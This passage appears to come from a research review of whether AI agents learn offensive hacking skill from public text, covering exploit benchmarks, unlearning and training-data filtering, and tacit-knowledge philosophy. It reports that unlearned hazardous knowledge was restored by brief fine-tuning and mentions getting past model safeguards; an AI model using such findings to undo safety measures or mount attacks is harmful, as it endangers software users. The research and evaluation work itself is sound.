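The flaws in all these tests are public, so an agent might be recalling an answer from its training data. Researchers can check by comparing how well agents do on flaws published before and after the model's knowledge cutoff. If agents depend on recalling particular flaws, they should do worse on the later ones.

| Test | Model | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff |
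|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
| CyberGym | GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
| CyberGym | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| CyberGym-E2E | Claude Opus 4.5, no cost limit | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| CyberGym-E2E | GPT-5.2 | 21.7% | 13.0% |
| Linux kernel fixes | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 58.6% of 58 | 52.4% of 42 |
| Linux kernel fixes | GPT-5.1 Codex | 48.3% of 58 | 45.2% of 42 |

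None of these differences is statistically significant. Mere recitation would have produced a collapse after the cutoff, and there is no sign of one.

The kernel results are the most persuasive, because researchers had published detailed write-ups and exploit code for many of those flaws, so the models had useful material to memorise. Pu and colleagues also checked that the earlier and later flaws were of similar kinds. GPT-4.1's results from code alone are informative too, because remembering a flaw helps an agent most when it has no description to work from. It reproduced 5 of the 142 later flaws, or 3.5%, the same as its rate on the whole set.

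Memory could still have helped, even though the tests didn't find a difference. Given the description, GPT-4.1 reproduced 8 of the later flaws, compared with the roughly 14 expected from its rate on the earlier ones. Chance could easily explain that shortfall, but so could a modest benefit from memory. For the stronger kernel agent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 14 points worse on the older flaws to 26 points better, so memory could be helping quite a lot without the test detecting it.

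The comparison also tests only memory of the particular flaw. A model that has never read about a flaw published last month has probably read earlier versions of the same program, the manual for the file format it accepts and thousands of reports of similar mistakes. This knowledge helps equally with flaws published before and after the cutoff, so the comparison can't measure its effect. The results therefore do little to weaken the claim about public knowledge. They suggest that agents apply general knowledge to new cases, which the claim depends on because an agent that could only repeat old answers would be of limited use as an attacker.

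### When a store of examples helps and when it hurts

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents perform better with a library of attack knowledge. It compared six automated penetration-testing systems, all running on the same model, DeepSeek V3.2. Each system had its own knowledge store, containing things like sample attacks and advice. The researchers ran every system with and without its store on 22 practice targets.

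Removing the store raised the total score of four systems and lowered that of two. Cruiser went from 42 points to 57. Its store included sample passwords, and the agent kept following their patterns and got stuck at the login page. Without the store, it found the right username and password by trial and error. Another system went from 83 to 90. The two that did worse lost 4 and 6 points. Each system had only two runs per target, so the smaller changes may well be noise.

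Most of the agents rarely consulted their knowledge stores. When they did, the material often didn't fit the target, so they looked for a flaw that wasn't there. In one run, an agent retrieved two relevant pieces of knowledge, tried the first, failed and never tried the second.

The exception was a known vulnerability in a widely used web server. Across 15 systems with two runs each, the agents matched the server to the right catalogue entry in 25 of 30 runs, mostly right after learning its version number. Only 8 of these runs ended in a successful exploit. In the other 17, the agent had identified the flaw but couldn't build a working attack. One system, CTFSOLVER, succeeded every time because its store contained a ready-made example for that flaw and the system ran its examples automatically. It failed when Peng and colleagues removed the store.

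DeepSeek V3.2 recalled enough to name the flaw, but not enough to exploit it reliably until it was given one stored example. This is the strongest evidence among these studies that an agent can depend on a specific answer rather than on general knowledge, but it comes from one system and one flaw. The result also depends on the model, since a different system exploited the same flaw more consistently with Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro than with DeepSeek V3.2. Peng and colleagues still recommend keeping an up-to-date store of known vulnerabilities, arguing that any model's training data eventually becomes outdated.

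CyberGym's descriptions always concern the flaw the agent is working on, while an agent using a general store has to judge which entries apply. This helps explain the contrast between the two. A short, relevant hint can help an agent more than a large library, and a misleading hint can leave it worse off than having no hint.

### Taking knowledge away

A more drastic experiment removes knowledge from the model itself. In unlearning, developers train a finished model further so that it loses a chosen subject and keeps everything else. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, of which 1,987 are about cybersecurity. The paper's unlearning method disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text and tries to leave that activity unchanged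 on ordinary text.

On a model with 7 billion parameters, the method cut the cybersecurity score from 44% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only about one point. Both scores come from quizzes, which don't measure whether a model can carry out an attack.

The loss was also easy to reverse. Łucki and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of the hazardous knowledge from models treated with this method by training them on ten unrelated examples. The knowledge must still have been in the models, because so few unrelated examples could hardly have taught it again.

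Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text about biological threats. The missing knowledge was much harder to restore. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, and the researchers saw no harm to unrelated abilities from the filtering. But the filtered models could still use the relevant information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, so lookup made up for much of the lost recall.

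The filtering results concern biology only, and there are reasons to expect filtering to protect less against hacking. An attacking agent usually has the target's source code or documentation, and it can download descriptions of known vulnerabilities and their fixes for free. Harmful text is also harder to separate from useful text. Programmers need to know how memory errors arise to avoid making them, but the same knowledge helps attackers, so a filter strict enough to matter would probably make the model worse at writing software. Biology has similar overlaps, but a model can be a good general assistant without knowing much virology, whereas ordinary programming is one of the main things companies sell these models for.

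A laboratory can also leave the knowledge in place and restrict its use, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.1. Anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards has a model that learned everything Mythos 5.1 did.

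## Knowing about attacks and being able to carry them out

The agents that Peng and colleagues tested usually recognised a known flaw in a web server but mostly failed to exploit it. Anyone who argues that reading is enough assumes that a system with the knowledge will also have the skill, and so has to treat such failures as incidental. Philosophers have disagreed about a general version of this assumption since the 1940s.

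### Knowing how and knowing that

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew the standard distinction between "knowing that" and "knowing how" in a 1945 lecture and developed it in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). "Knowing that" means knowing a fact, such as that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, while "knowing how" means being able to do something well, such as swim or tell a joke. Ryle was attacking the idea that a skill is a stock of facts that the skilled person consults before acting.

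Ryle's main argument is a regress. Suppose that acting intelligently always required first considering some fact about how to act. People can also consider facts well or badly. A chess player, for example, may recall a maxim that is irrelevant to the position. To pick the right maxim, the player would first have to consider a fact about which maxims to consider, and so on forever. People do act intelligently, so Ryle concluded that at some point they must act well without first considering a fact. He also imagined a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule and tactical tip he can think of. The weak player learns to recite them all but still plays badly.

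Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that the regress never starts. It requires that doing something always uses knowledge of how to do it, and that using a fact always means considering it. But people digest food without using knowledge of how to do it, so the first claim holds only for deliberate actions. And people who open a door use the fact that turning the handle opens it without deliberately calling that fact to mind. If considering a fact needn't be deliberate, it requires no further know-how.

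On their own account, a woman who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way for her to ride one. She must also grasp this fact in a practical way. If she had only watched a cyclist and been told, correctly, "that is a way for you to ride", she would know the same fact but would probably still fall off. Critics, including the philosopher John Koethe, objected that grasping a fact in a practical way sounds a lot like know-how under another name.

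If Ryle is right, a machine that has read everything ever published about hacking may be like the chess player with the memorised tips. It could answer every question and still attack badly, and more tips wouldn't help. But Ryle's view doesn't rule out a skilled machine, because he thought of a skill as a set of dispositions to respond well in varied situations. People acquire these dispositions through practice, and training might give them to a machine too.

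If Stanley and Williamson are right, an expert attacker's know-how is knowledge of a fact, which makes it seem more like something a reader could learn. But they wouldn't expect reading always to be enough, because a manual can state a fact in a form its reader can't act on. They also hold that a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play. In the same sense, a language model that can only write text might know how to carry out an attack and lack only the means, which connecting it to tools would provide.

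On both views, then, a machine could pass every exam about hacking and still be unable to carry out an attack. Finding such a machine wouldn't settle the philosophers' dispute, but it would matter whether the machine needed more facts, better tools or different training.

### Good marks and poor results

In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models both knowledge tests and practical ones. The knowledge tests are mostly multiple-choice questions on subjects such as cryptography and network security. The practical tests include capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges (simulated networks) and 20-minute matches in which agents attack each other's machines while defending their own. The researchers summarize the models' scores as 70–89% on knowledge and 20–50% on execution.

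The gap between knowledge and practical ability is less clear in the full results. GPT-5 got 61% on one of the knowledge tests, 58% on the easier capture-the-flag tasks and 60% on the cyber ranges. Percentages from different tests also aren't directly comparable, since a harder knowledge test would have narrowed the gap. The matches are especially hard to interpret because they can end in a draw, so evenly matched agents will each win less than half of them.

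A comparison between models is more convincing:

| Model | Security quiz (CyberMetric) | Easier capture-the-flag tasks | Harder capture-the-flag tasks (Cybench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 67% | 31% |
| alias0 | 88% | 67% | 14% |
| Qwen3 32B | 88% | 45% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 58% | 28% |

The four models scored within two points of one another on the quiz, but the best solved three times as many of the harder tasks as the worst. GPT-5 had the lowest quiz score and did nearly three times as well as Qwen3 on Cybench. The quiz therefore doesn't measure whatever separates these models in practice. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the two alias models, but the contrast between GPT-5 and Qwen3 doesn't depend on how well the alias models did. Even alias1 solved only 6 of 27 tasks on industrial and mobile robots, mostly the simpler ones.

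Amazon found a similar split when it compared two of its own models. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nova Premier clearly beat its predecessor, Nova Pro, on security questions but did no better on 40 public capture-the-flag tasks. Of the six attempts the paper describes in detail, Nova Premier finished the simplest, which needed only a standard tool. In four others, it identified a sensible approach but stopped before the end. For example, it saw how to rebuild a damaged encryption key but never did the arithmetic.

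In the sixth attempt, Amazon's content filter blocked the model before it could produce an exploit. Krishna and colleagues suspect that cautious training, more than a lack of skill, also explains many of the unfinished attempts. They may be right, and that possibility makes the result much weaker evidence of a gap between knowledge and skill, because a model that stops early due to safety training will look unskilled whether or not it is.

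In *Watching Agents Work*, Tarun Koyalwar, a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, had Anthropic models up to Opus 4.8 and several openly available Chinese models try to break into 54 practice websites without source code or hints. To study how the agents failed, he read the logs of 54 failures by hand (the match with the number of websites is a coincidence). In 46 of them, the agent attacked the right flaw but couldn't complete the attack. The agent failed to find the flaw in only one case.

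In some of these failures, the agent had the right information but didn't act on it correctly. One agent named the right vulnerability and the right technique three times in 40 turns and did something else each time. Another worked out the whole attack correctly but failed because it didn't properly encode one character. A third read the correct address in a settings file and then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong one.

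When the agents succeeded, they usually started by guessing the exact type of flaw from what they saw, without the methodical survey that human testers learn to do first. These guesses were nearly always right and took less work than a systematic search. This resembles the way an experienced firefighter recognises a typical fire, and Koyalwar thinks the models learned it from text on the public internet. If so, they learned from that text to recognise flaws as an expert would, but not to exploit them reliably.

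The proportions would be different in other settings. A practice website has a limited number of pages and is built around a flaw, so there isn't much to search. When Shi and colleagues gave agents large programs and no description of the flaw, nearly all of GPT-5.4's failures were failures to trigger a crash. Koyalwar also cautions that in his 46 cases, the model may have lacked the ability to finish, or may have had it and not shown it in that run. His two methods for separating these possibilities disagreed by a factor of about five.

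If execution is the problem, better tools should help, and some evidence suggests they do. In its review of earlier studies, *PentestChain* (Patel, Almaiah et al., 2026) describes a recurring "knowledge-execution gap" in small and mid-sized models, which often describe an attack correctly but fail to carry it out. Tools that accept only inputs in a fixed format recovered much of the lost performance. Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's stated intentions into exact commands. With it, models not tuned for security work succeeded in multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines.

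Such a toolkit gives the model some of the skill as well as the means to act, because its programmers had to know which commands would carry out each intended action. This partly supports the case for public knowledge, since know-how written into a program can be published and copied like any other text. But the success of the whole system doesn't show that the model itself had the skill.

### The same flaws with better models

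Testing different models on the same flaws, with the same supplied information, shows more directly what is missing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, using flaws that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the programs in web pages. Opus 4.6 built working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same test and gained partial control of the program in another 29 attempts.

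These figures count successful attempts, so they don't mean that Mythos Preview exploited 181 different flaws. The test left out the browser's process sandbox, which is meant to keep a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, so an exploit that passed the test wouldn't have been enough to take over a Firefox user's machine.

The difference is still very large, and memory probably doesn't explain it, because Opus 4.6 had found these flaws only recently. Memory did play a part in a few tests on older Linux flaws, where Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs.

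Carlini and colleagues saw the same pattern in a broader test on about a thousand open-source projects, which required models to find flaws as well as exploit them. They ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts input. Mythos Preview produced two to four times as many basic crashes as Opus 4.6, depending on how crashes are counted. Mythos Preview also achieved the most severe outcome, full control of what the program does next, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did.

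Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It found the improvement in discovering flaws harder to judge, because companies spent far more on searching for them once they had the model.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of where models get stuck. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Edge. V8 is a difficult target. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit submitted for one of these flaws, even though it has already published the fixes. The agent gets a short description of the flaw, the fix, the source code and copies of V8 to run, with V8's defences switched on.

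Lee and Brumley divide exploitation into steps of increasing difficulty. First, the agent's input must reach the code that the fix changed. Next, it must make the flawed version behave differently from the repaired one, typically by crashing it, which is roughly what a proof of concept does. The agent must then turn a crash into controlled access to memory, at first only inside V8's own sandbox, an area of memory meant to contain the damage, and then outside it. In the last step, the agent makes the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Software checks every step, so an agent can't pass by claiming to have succeeded. It checks the first two steps by recording which code ran and comparing the flawed version with the repaired one, and the later steps by using secret values that change with each try.

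The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each selected model reached each rung in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Some control outside it | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
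| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

Nearly every model could read the fix and reach the right code, but they differed in what they could do next. They all had the same documents and tools, so the difference must lie in the models. The weaker models stalled with widely varying amounts of their 300-turn budget left, so a lack of time doesn't explain why they stalled.

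The type of flaw also mattered, at least to the weaker models. They made the most progress with flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact code format for browsers, where the steps from flaw to controlled access are few and well documented. They made almost no progress with flaws in the compiler that translates JavaScript while it runs, which require reasoning about how several stages of translation affect one another. Mythos Preview exploited both kinds, so the weaker models seem to have depended more on documented methods.

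Lee and Brumley also tested coaching, in which the software occasionally reminded the agent to submit its work, warned it that it was running out of turns or told it to keep going. These reminders contained no technical information, but with them GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13. Some of what looks like missing skill is therefore skill that the agent has but didn't use in a particular run, a possibility Koyalwar couldn't measure. However, coaching didn't get GPT-5.5 to the top, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with it, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors.

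GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw to run its own code when it used OpenAI's agent software, at an average cost of about $10 a run. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview did this with 21 flaws, counting runs both with and without coaching. Anthropic ran its own models and sent the results to the benchmark's creators, who checked them.

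That was in May 2026. OpenAI has since released its next generation, and *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra a score of 100% on the benchmark, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI doesn't define the score, which could be the share of flaws fully exploited or the average progress up the ladder. A perfect score means much the same either way, and it leaves little room to measure further progress. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on both ExploitBench and the Firefox test.

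According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company doubted the perfect score because the older flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on this test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed a limit on the number of turns.

Memory may not explain all of the drop from 100% to 39%. Lee and Brumley drew their flaws from a public collection of V8 exploits, whereas OpenAI says that some of the newer flaws may not allow an attacker to run code, so 100% may be out of reach on those. Astra also used two zero-days that nobody had published, so it can't have been repeating someone else's account of them.

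### Where the skill came from

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these hacking capabilities, and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. In their view, whatever makes a model better at fixing flaws also makes it better at exploiting them.

If that is right, it supports the claim about public knowledge, because a general-purpose model became an expert attacker without being trained specifically to attack. But the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out exploit write-ups and security exercises, which the general training material may well have included. Showing how much they contributed would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without them, which Anthropic hasn't published.

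The improvement in coding is also unlikely to have come from reading alone. Developers commonly have models write programs, run them and learn from whether they pass automatic tests. A model trained this way has practised something closely related to exploitation, so its success is consistent with Ryle's view. Whether it could have learned the same skill from texts without practice depends partly on how much of an expert's skill is tacit, meaning that nobody has put it into words.

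Koyalwar regards his results as outside confirmation of Anthropic's account, since the models he tested showed skill even though he gave them no method. This shows that they didn't need instructions from him, but not what their developers had trained them on. He also found little advantage in size, and in one family the smaller model beat the larger by 32 websites to 26. On ExploitBench, however, the bigger Anthropic models generally got further. Practice websites may be too easy for any extra ability in the bigger models to make a difference.

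How much originality these attacks require is also debatable. Carlini and colleagues describe writing exploits as mostly a matter of combining well-understood techniques, and point out that most human attackers reuse known methods too. If so, public text would be a good source of the techniques, and the hard part would be combining them. But one of Mythos Preview's ExploitBench solutions seems to have gone beyond known methods. It worked almost every time, while the known public exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time. Lee told Cheng and colleagues that he had once discussed the same plan in private with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and that they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public description of the technique.

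Later evidence will be harder to interpret because, as Koyalwar notes, vendors have started to release models tuned for security work. Epoch AI includes a score for one of these, GPT-5.5-cyber. A tuned model may succeed because it was trained on private exercises. Tuning may also do little more than stop a model from refusing, in which case a higher score wouldn't mean that the model had learned anything.

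### People with chatbots, and agents without them

RAND, an American research institute, has compared people advised by an AI system with AI systems that did the work themselves. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers the human side of the comparison. The participants included novices and technically skilled people, some with a background in security. They worked on capture-the-flag tasks and could use the leading chatbots of August 2025, with eight hours for the harder tasks.

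The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, though the study may have missed a small benefit. Almost nobody solved the harder tasks, even with a chatbot's help. Participants could question a knowledgeable chatbot for a whole working day, but they mostly failed to turn its answers into a successful attack, which is consistent with Ryle's chess example.

For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND gave the same tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every task in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. Their instructions contained almost no security expertise, and people stepped in only when a program froze.

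We can't tell from RAND's comparison how much the tools contributed, because the models were newer as well as able to act for themselves. One model also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target, and nobody was defending any of the targets. Still, a would-be attacker in 2025 could get advice but had to carry it out, while by April 2026, on tasks like these, they needed only to be able to install Claude Code.

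## Whether expert skill can be learned from texts

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how they do it. If expert attackers depend on such knowledge, an AI system could read everything they have published and still lack it.

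Polanyi also had a political reason to like the idea. According to the historian Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Polanyi feared that governments would take control of science. If scientific knowledge was too personal for a state to possess, that was a reason to leave scientists alone. Later researchers kept the concept and studied how particular skills spread. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) lists laser-building, nuclear weapons, biological procedures and veterinary surgery among the fields where they found tacit knowledge in use.

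### Unsaid or unsayable

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Once somebody writes down knowledge that was merely unwritten, it is available to every reader, including an AI system, but more publishing won't help with knowledge that can't be written down.

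Collins thinks some knowledge is impossible to state. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) uses algebra as an example. A pupil has to know that "x" means the same in chalk as in print, and the same on Tuesday as on Monday, but that it may stand for a different number in the next problem. Anyone who tries to write out all such rules ends up with something like a list of every use of "x" so far, and Collins argues that this list couldn't guide the next use.

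In a 2010 book, Collins argued that society as a whole holds one important kind of tacit knowledge. According to Taber's review of the book, people draw on their community's collective knowledge to interpret social situations in a way that machines can't. Collins distinguishes this from the craft knowledge that laboratories often can't pass on without exchanging staff. An attacker needs much more social knowledge to deceive an employee than to crash a program.

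### Building a laser from published papers

Collins's best-known evidence is about craft knowledge. In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, which worked at a higher gas pressure than anyone else had managed. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists, and later those at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. Success was easy to recognise because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

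Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even counting unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded after the Canadians had all learned from another laboratory, through visits, phone calls or staff transfers. Another British group built what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser, but couldn't get it to work and gave up.

Scientists deliberately left some of the missing knowledge out of their papers. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which protected their secrets because the visitors didn't know what to ask.

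The makers also didn't fully understand their own machines. One had four theories of how the laser worked that all contradicted each other. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and suggested that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found the machining impossible. But another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

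Nobody had noticed some other crucial facts. For example, the wire between a large capacitor (a device that stores electric charge) and the top electrode had to be short. Scientists who had visited a working laser copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. Those who had only a circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench because it was heavy, which made the wire too long. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't show wire lengths.

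Once someone has noticed that the wire must be short, they can explain it in a sentence. The study is therefore much better evidence that texts omit some knowledge than that some knowledge can't be written down. Collins allows that a laboratory might succeed from publications alone. He mentions a later, unusually detailed article with scale drawings and part numbers. An American group was using it to build a laser, though the group's first step was to phone the article's authors to check the measurements.

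His two accounts also differ on how good the papers were. In 1974 he reported that some scientists considered the early articles more misleading than helpful, but in 2021 he remembered "very good information in the journals". If the earlier account is right, more of the failures were due to secrecy and fewer to missing tacit knowledge.

### Designing a bomb and building one

An American experiment on nuclear weapons, however, seems to support the view that expert skill can be learned from texts. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, has published newly declassified records of the Nth Country Experiment, which ran at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California from 1964 to 1967. Livermore hired recent physics PhDs with no weapons experience and asked them to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. Three took part, but only two at a time, because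 one replaced another who dropped out. After about three person-years of work, the laboratory's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that the skill of designing nuclear weapons can disappear even if the textbooks survive. If design work stopped and the last designers trained no successors, they write, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". Anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to recreate much of the skill.

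MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives some of their evidence. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first bomb, because the job would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. Working from a spy's detailed description, the Soviet Union took four years to copy the American bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on it. Decades later, American designers still insisted that computer simulations hadn't replaced human judgement.

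These delays are a poor measure of the importance of tacit knowledge because the Soviet Union also had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi point out. Livermore's designers did not have that problem. Dennis reports that they started in the 1950s with access to all of Los Alamos's documents, and their first two tests failed. But they were also trying designs and materials unlike those of Los Alamos, so inexperience may not fully explain the failures.

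The Nth Country Experiment doesn't refute MacKenzie and Spinardi, because nobody built the weapon. A paper design doesn't show whether the young physicists could have made the parts, assembled them and dealt with whatever went wrong, and those steps require much of the tacit knowledge. Even the judgement that the design was credible came from experts with practical experience, and the physicists couldn't have got it from their reading.

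The same problem arose in 1976, when a Princeton undergraduate wrote a paper on bomb design, largely from public sources. His supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, later wrote that asking whether the bomb would explode made no sense because the design was far too sketchy.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might make a crude nuclear device fairly quickly, so their evidence doesn't show that reading is useless. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on.

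### What security experts learn by practice

Knowing what security experts do helps show how far this carries over to hacking. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) studied 16 experienced reverse engineers, who work out what a program does, usually without its source code. Each participant redid a recent job while an interviewer with six years' experience in the field asked about their decisions. All but one shared their screen. The researchers wanted to watch the work because experts who describe it from memory tend to leave out steps they take automatically.

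The participants usually began with an overview of the program, then scanned the parts that looked promising, and then set up small experiments to answer specific questions. Thirteen tested their ideas by running the program. They read line by line only when the code was simple or running it was too much trouble, and the researchers never saw anyone read more than 50 lines this way.

Experience guided them throughout. Fifteen of the 16 formed ideas about a program by noticing that something in it resembled a case they had seen before. One was reading an unpromising part of a card game's code when he saw it count from 0 to 51 and realised that it represented a deck of cards. He also knew the specific ways his favourite tool tended to be wrong. In 2018, the same research group interviewed 25 hackers and software testers and also found that experts rely heavily on past experience when they look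 for vulnerabilities.

Much of this is easy to put into words. Anyone can understand the clue about the cards, or the advice to start with the largest function if nothing else stands out. Several participants said some of their steps were confidential, such as the lists of keywords they searched for, but those are secrets rather than tacit knowledge. It is harder to explain how an expert picks out the one useful resemblance in thousands of lines of code. Like Ryle's weak chess player, a beginner could memorise all the advice and still apply it to the wrong part of the program.

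The study is limited as evidence about learning from texts. Its participants were volunteers re-enacting jobs they had already finished. The researchers didn't separate what participants had learned by practice from what they had learned from books, and ten participants consulted technical documentation as they worked, so "experience" may include a good deal of reading.

### How software differs from lasers and bombs

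An exploit is itself a text, so someone who has written a complete and correct one has nothing left to manufacture, whereas someone who has designed a bomb still has to build it.

Software is also easy to copy exactly, whereas the British group with the failed laser couldn't tell how their copy differed from the original. Published code also has to contain details that its author might not think worth mentioning. A scientist could describe a laser without giving the length of a wire, but a program with a necessary instruction missing won't work. Code can still depend on unstated details of the machine it runs on, which may differ on someone else's computer.

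Like a hacker, a laser builder knew at once whether an attempt had worked. But each new version of the laser could take days or weeks to build, while someone with a local copy of a program can often try again within seconds. After enough tries, they may find the equivalent of the short wire by chance, without suspecting that it matters, but a system that can only read can't experiment this way.

Security researchers also have better reasons to publish than the laser builders did. Scientists at small laboratories told Collins that they kept quiet because larger laboratories might take their ideas and get ahead. Security researchers often get credit, and sometimes money, for demonstrations that others can check, and many explain how they arrived at them. Much still stays secret, especially when a flaw is valuable, but a reader has far more to learn from than the laser builders had.

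Some skills are also built into tools. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a technique for copying DNA, which at first depended on one technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Now laboratories buy a machine and learn to operate it. Free security tools likewise let users benefit from skills they never learned.

### Patterns that nobody stated

Even so, the comparison with laser builders may underestimate what a language model can learn from text. The scientists read a modest number of papers in search of instructions, whereas a model trains on vastly more text, and any regularity that helps it predict the next word can shape its parameters, even one that no author noticed. For example, English speakers say "a lovely little old table" and not "an old little lovely table", though few could state the rule. Language models follow it too, and they could learn it from ordinary sentences without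 reading a grammar book.

Language models are a serious problem for Collins's argument about algebra. Their training text contains something like his list of past uses of "x", and they now use the letter correctly in equations that nobody has written before. A large enough collection of examples can therefore guide future use, at least for a learner that generalises well.

It is less clear how well hacking can be learned from texts. Koyalwar's agents seemed to have learned some of an expert's ability to spot flaws from public text, but the small model that Chen and colleagues trained on worked exploits gained no general skill.

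A reasonable reply is that published examples mostly record successes. Collins compares most accounts of scientific work to a ship in a bottle, which people see only once it is finished. Exploit write-ups have a similar bias, because people seldom publish their failed attempts. Votipka and colleagues had to encourage their participants to show the steps that hadn't helped.

An invented example shows why the failures matter. Suppose that 1 in 100 suspicious places in a program turns out to be exploitable, and that 90% of the exploitable ones share some feature. If 90% of the dead ends share it too, finding the feature doesn't help, and the chance of success is still 1%. But if only 1% of the dead ends have it, the chance rises to almost half:

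$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 0.48$$

Someone who has seen only the successes can't tell which of these situations they are in.

This gap matters less than it might seem for recognising flaws. Models also read huge amounts of code in which nobody has found a vulnerability, and public reports of ordinary bugs that don't affect security, so they can compare these with the successes. The gap is probably larger for the later stages of an attack. Few people publish a record of the hours they spent trying the wrong approach on a real flaw, including the signs that it wasn't working and when they gave up on it. This might help explain why some of Koyalwar's agents found the right flaw and then kept repeating a move that failed, though there are other possible causes.

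Forum questions and the revision histories of programs preserve some of these failures. Developers can supply the missing examples by training a model on its own attempts, both successful and failed. But such a model has had practice, even if its users later allow it only to read.

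## What can be worked out by reading source code

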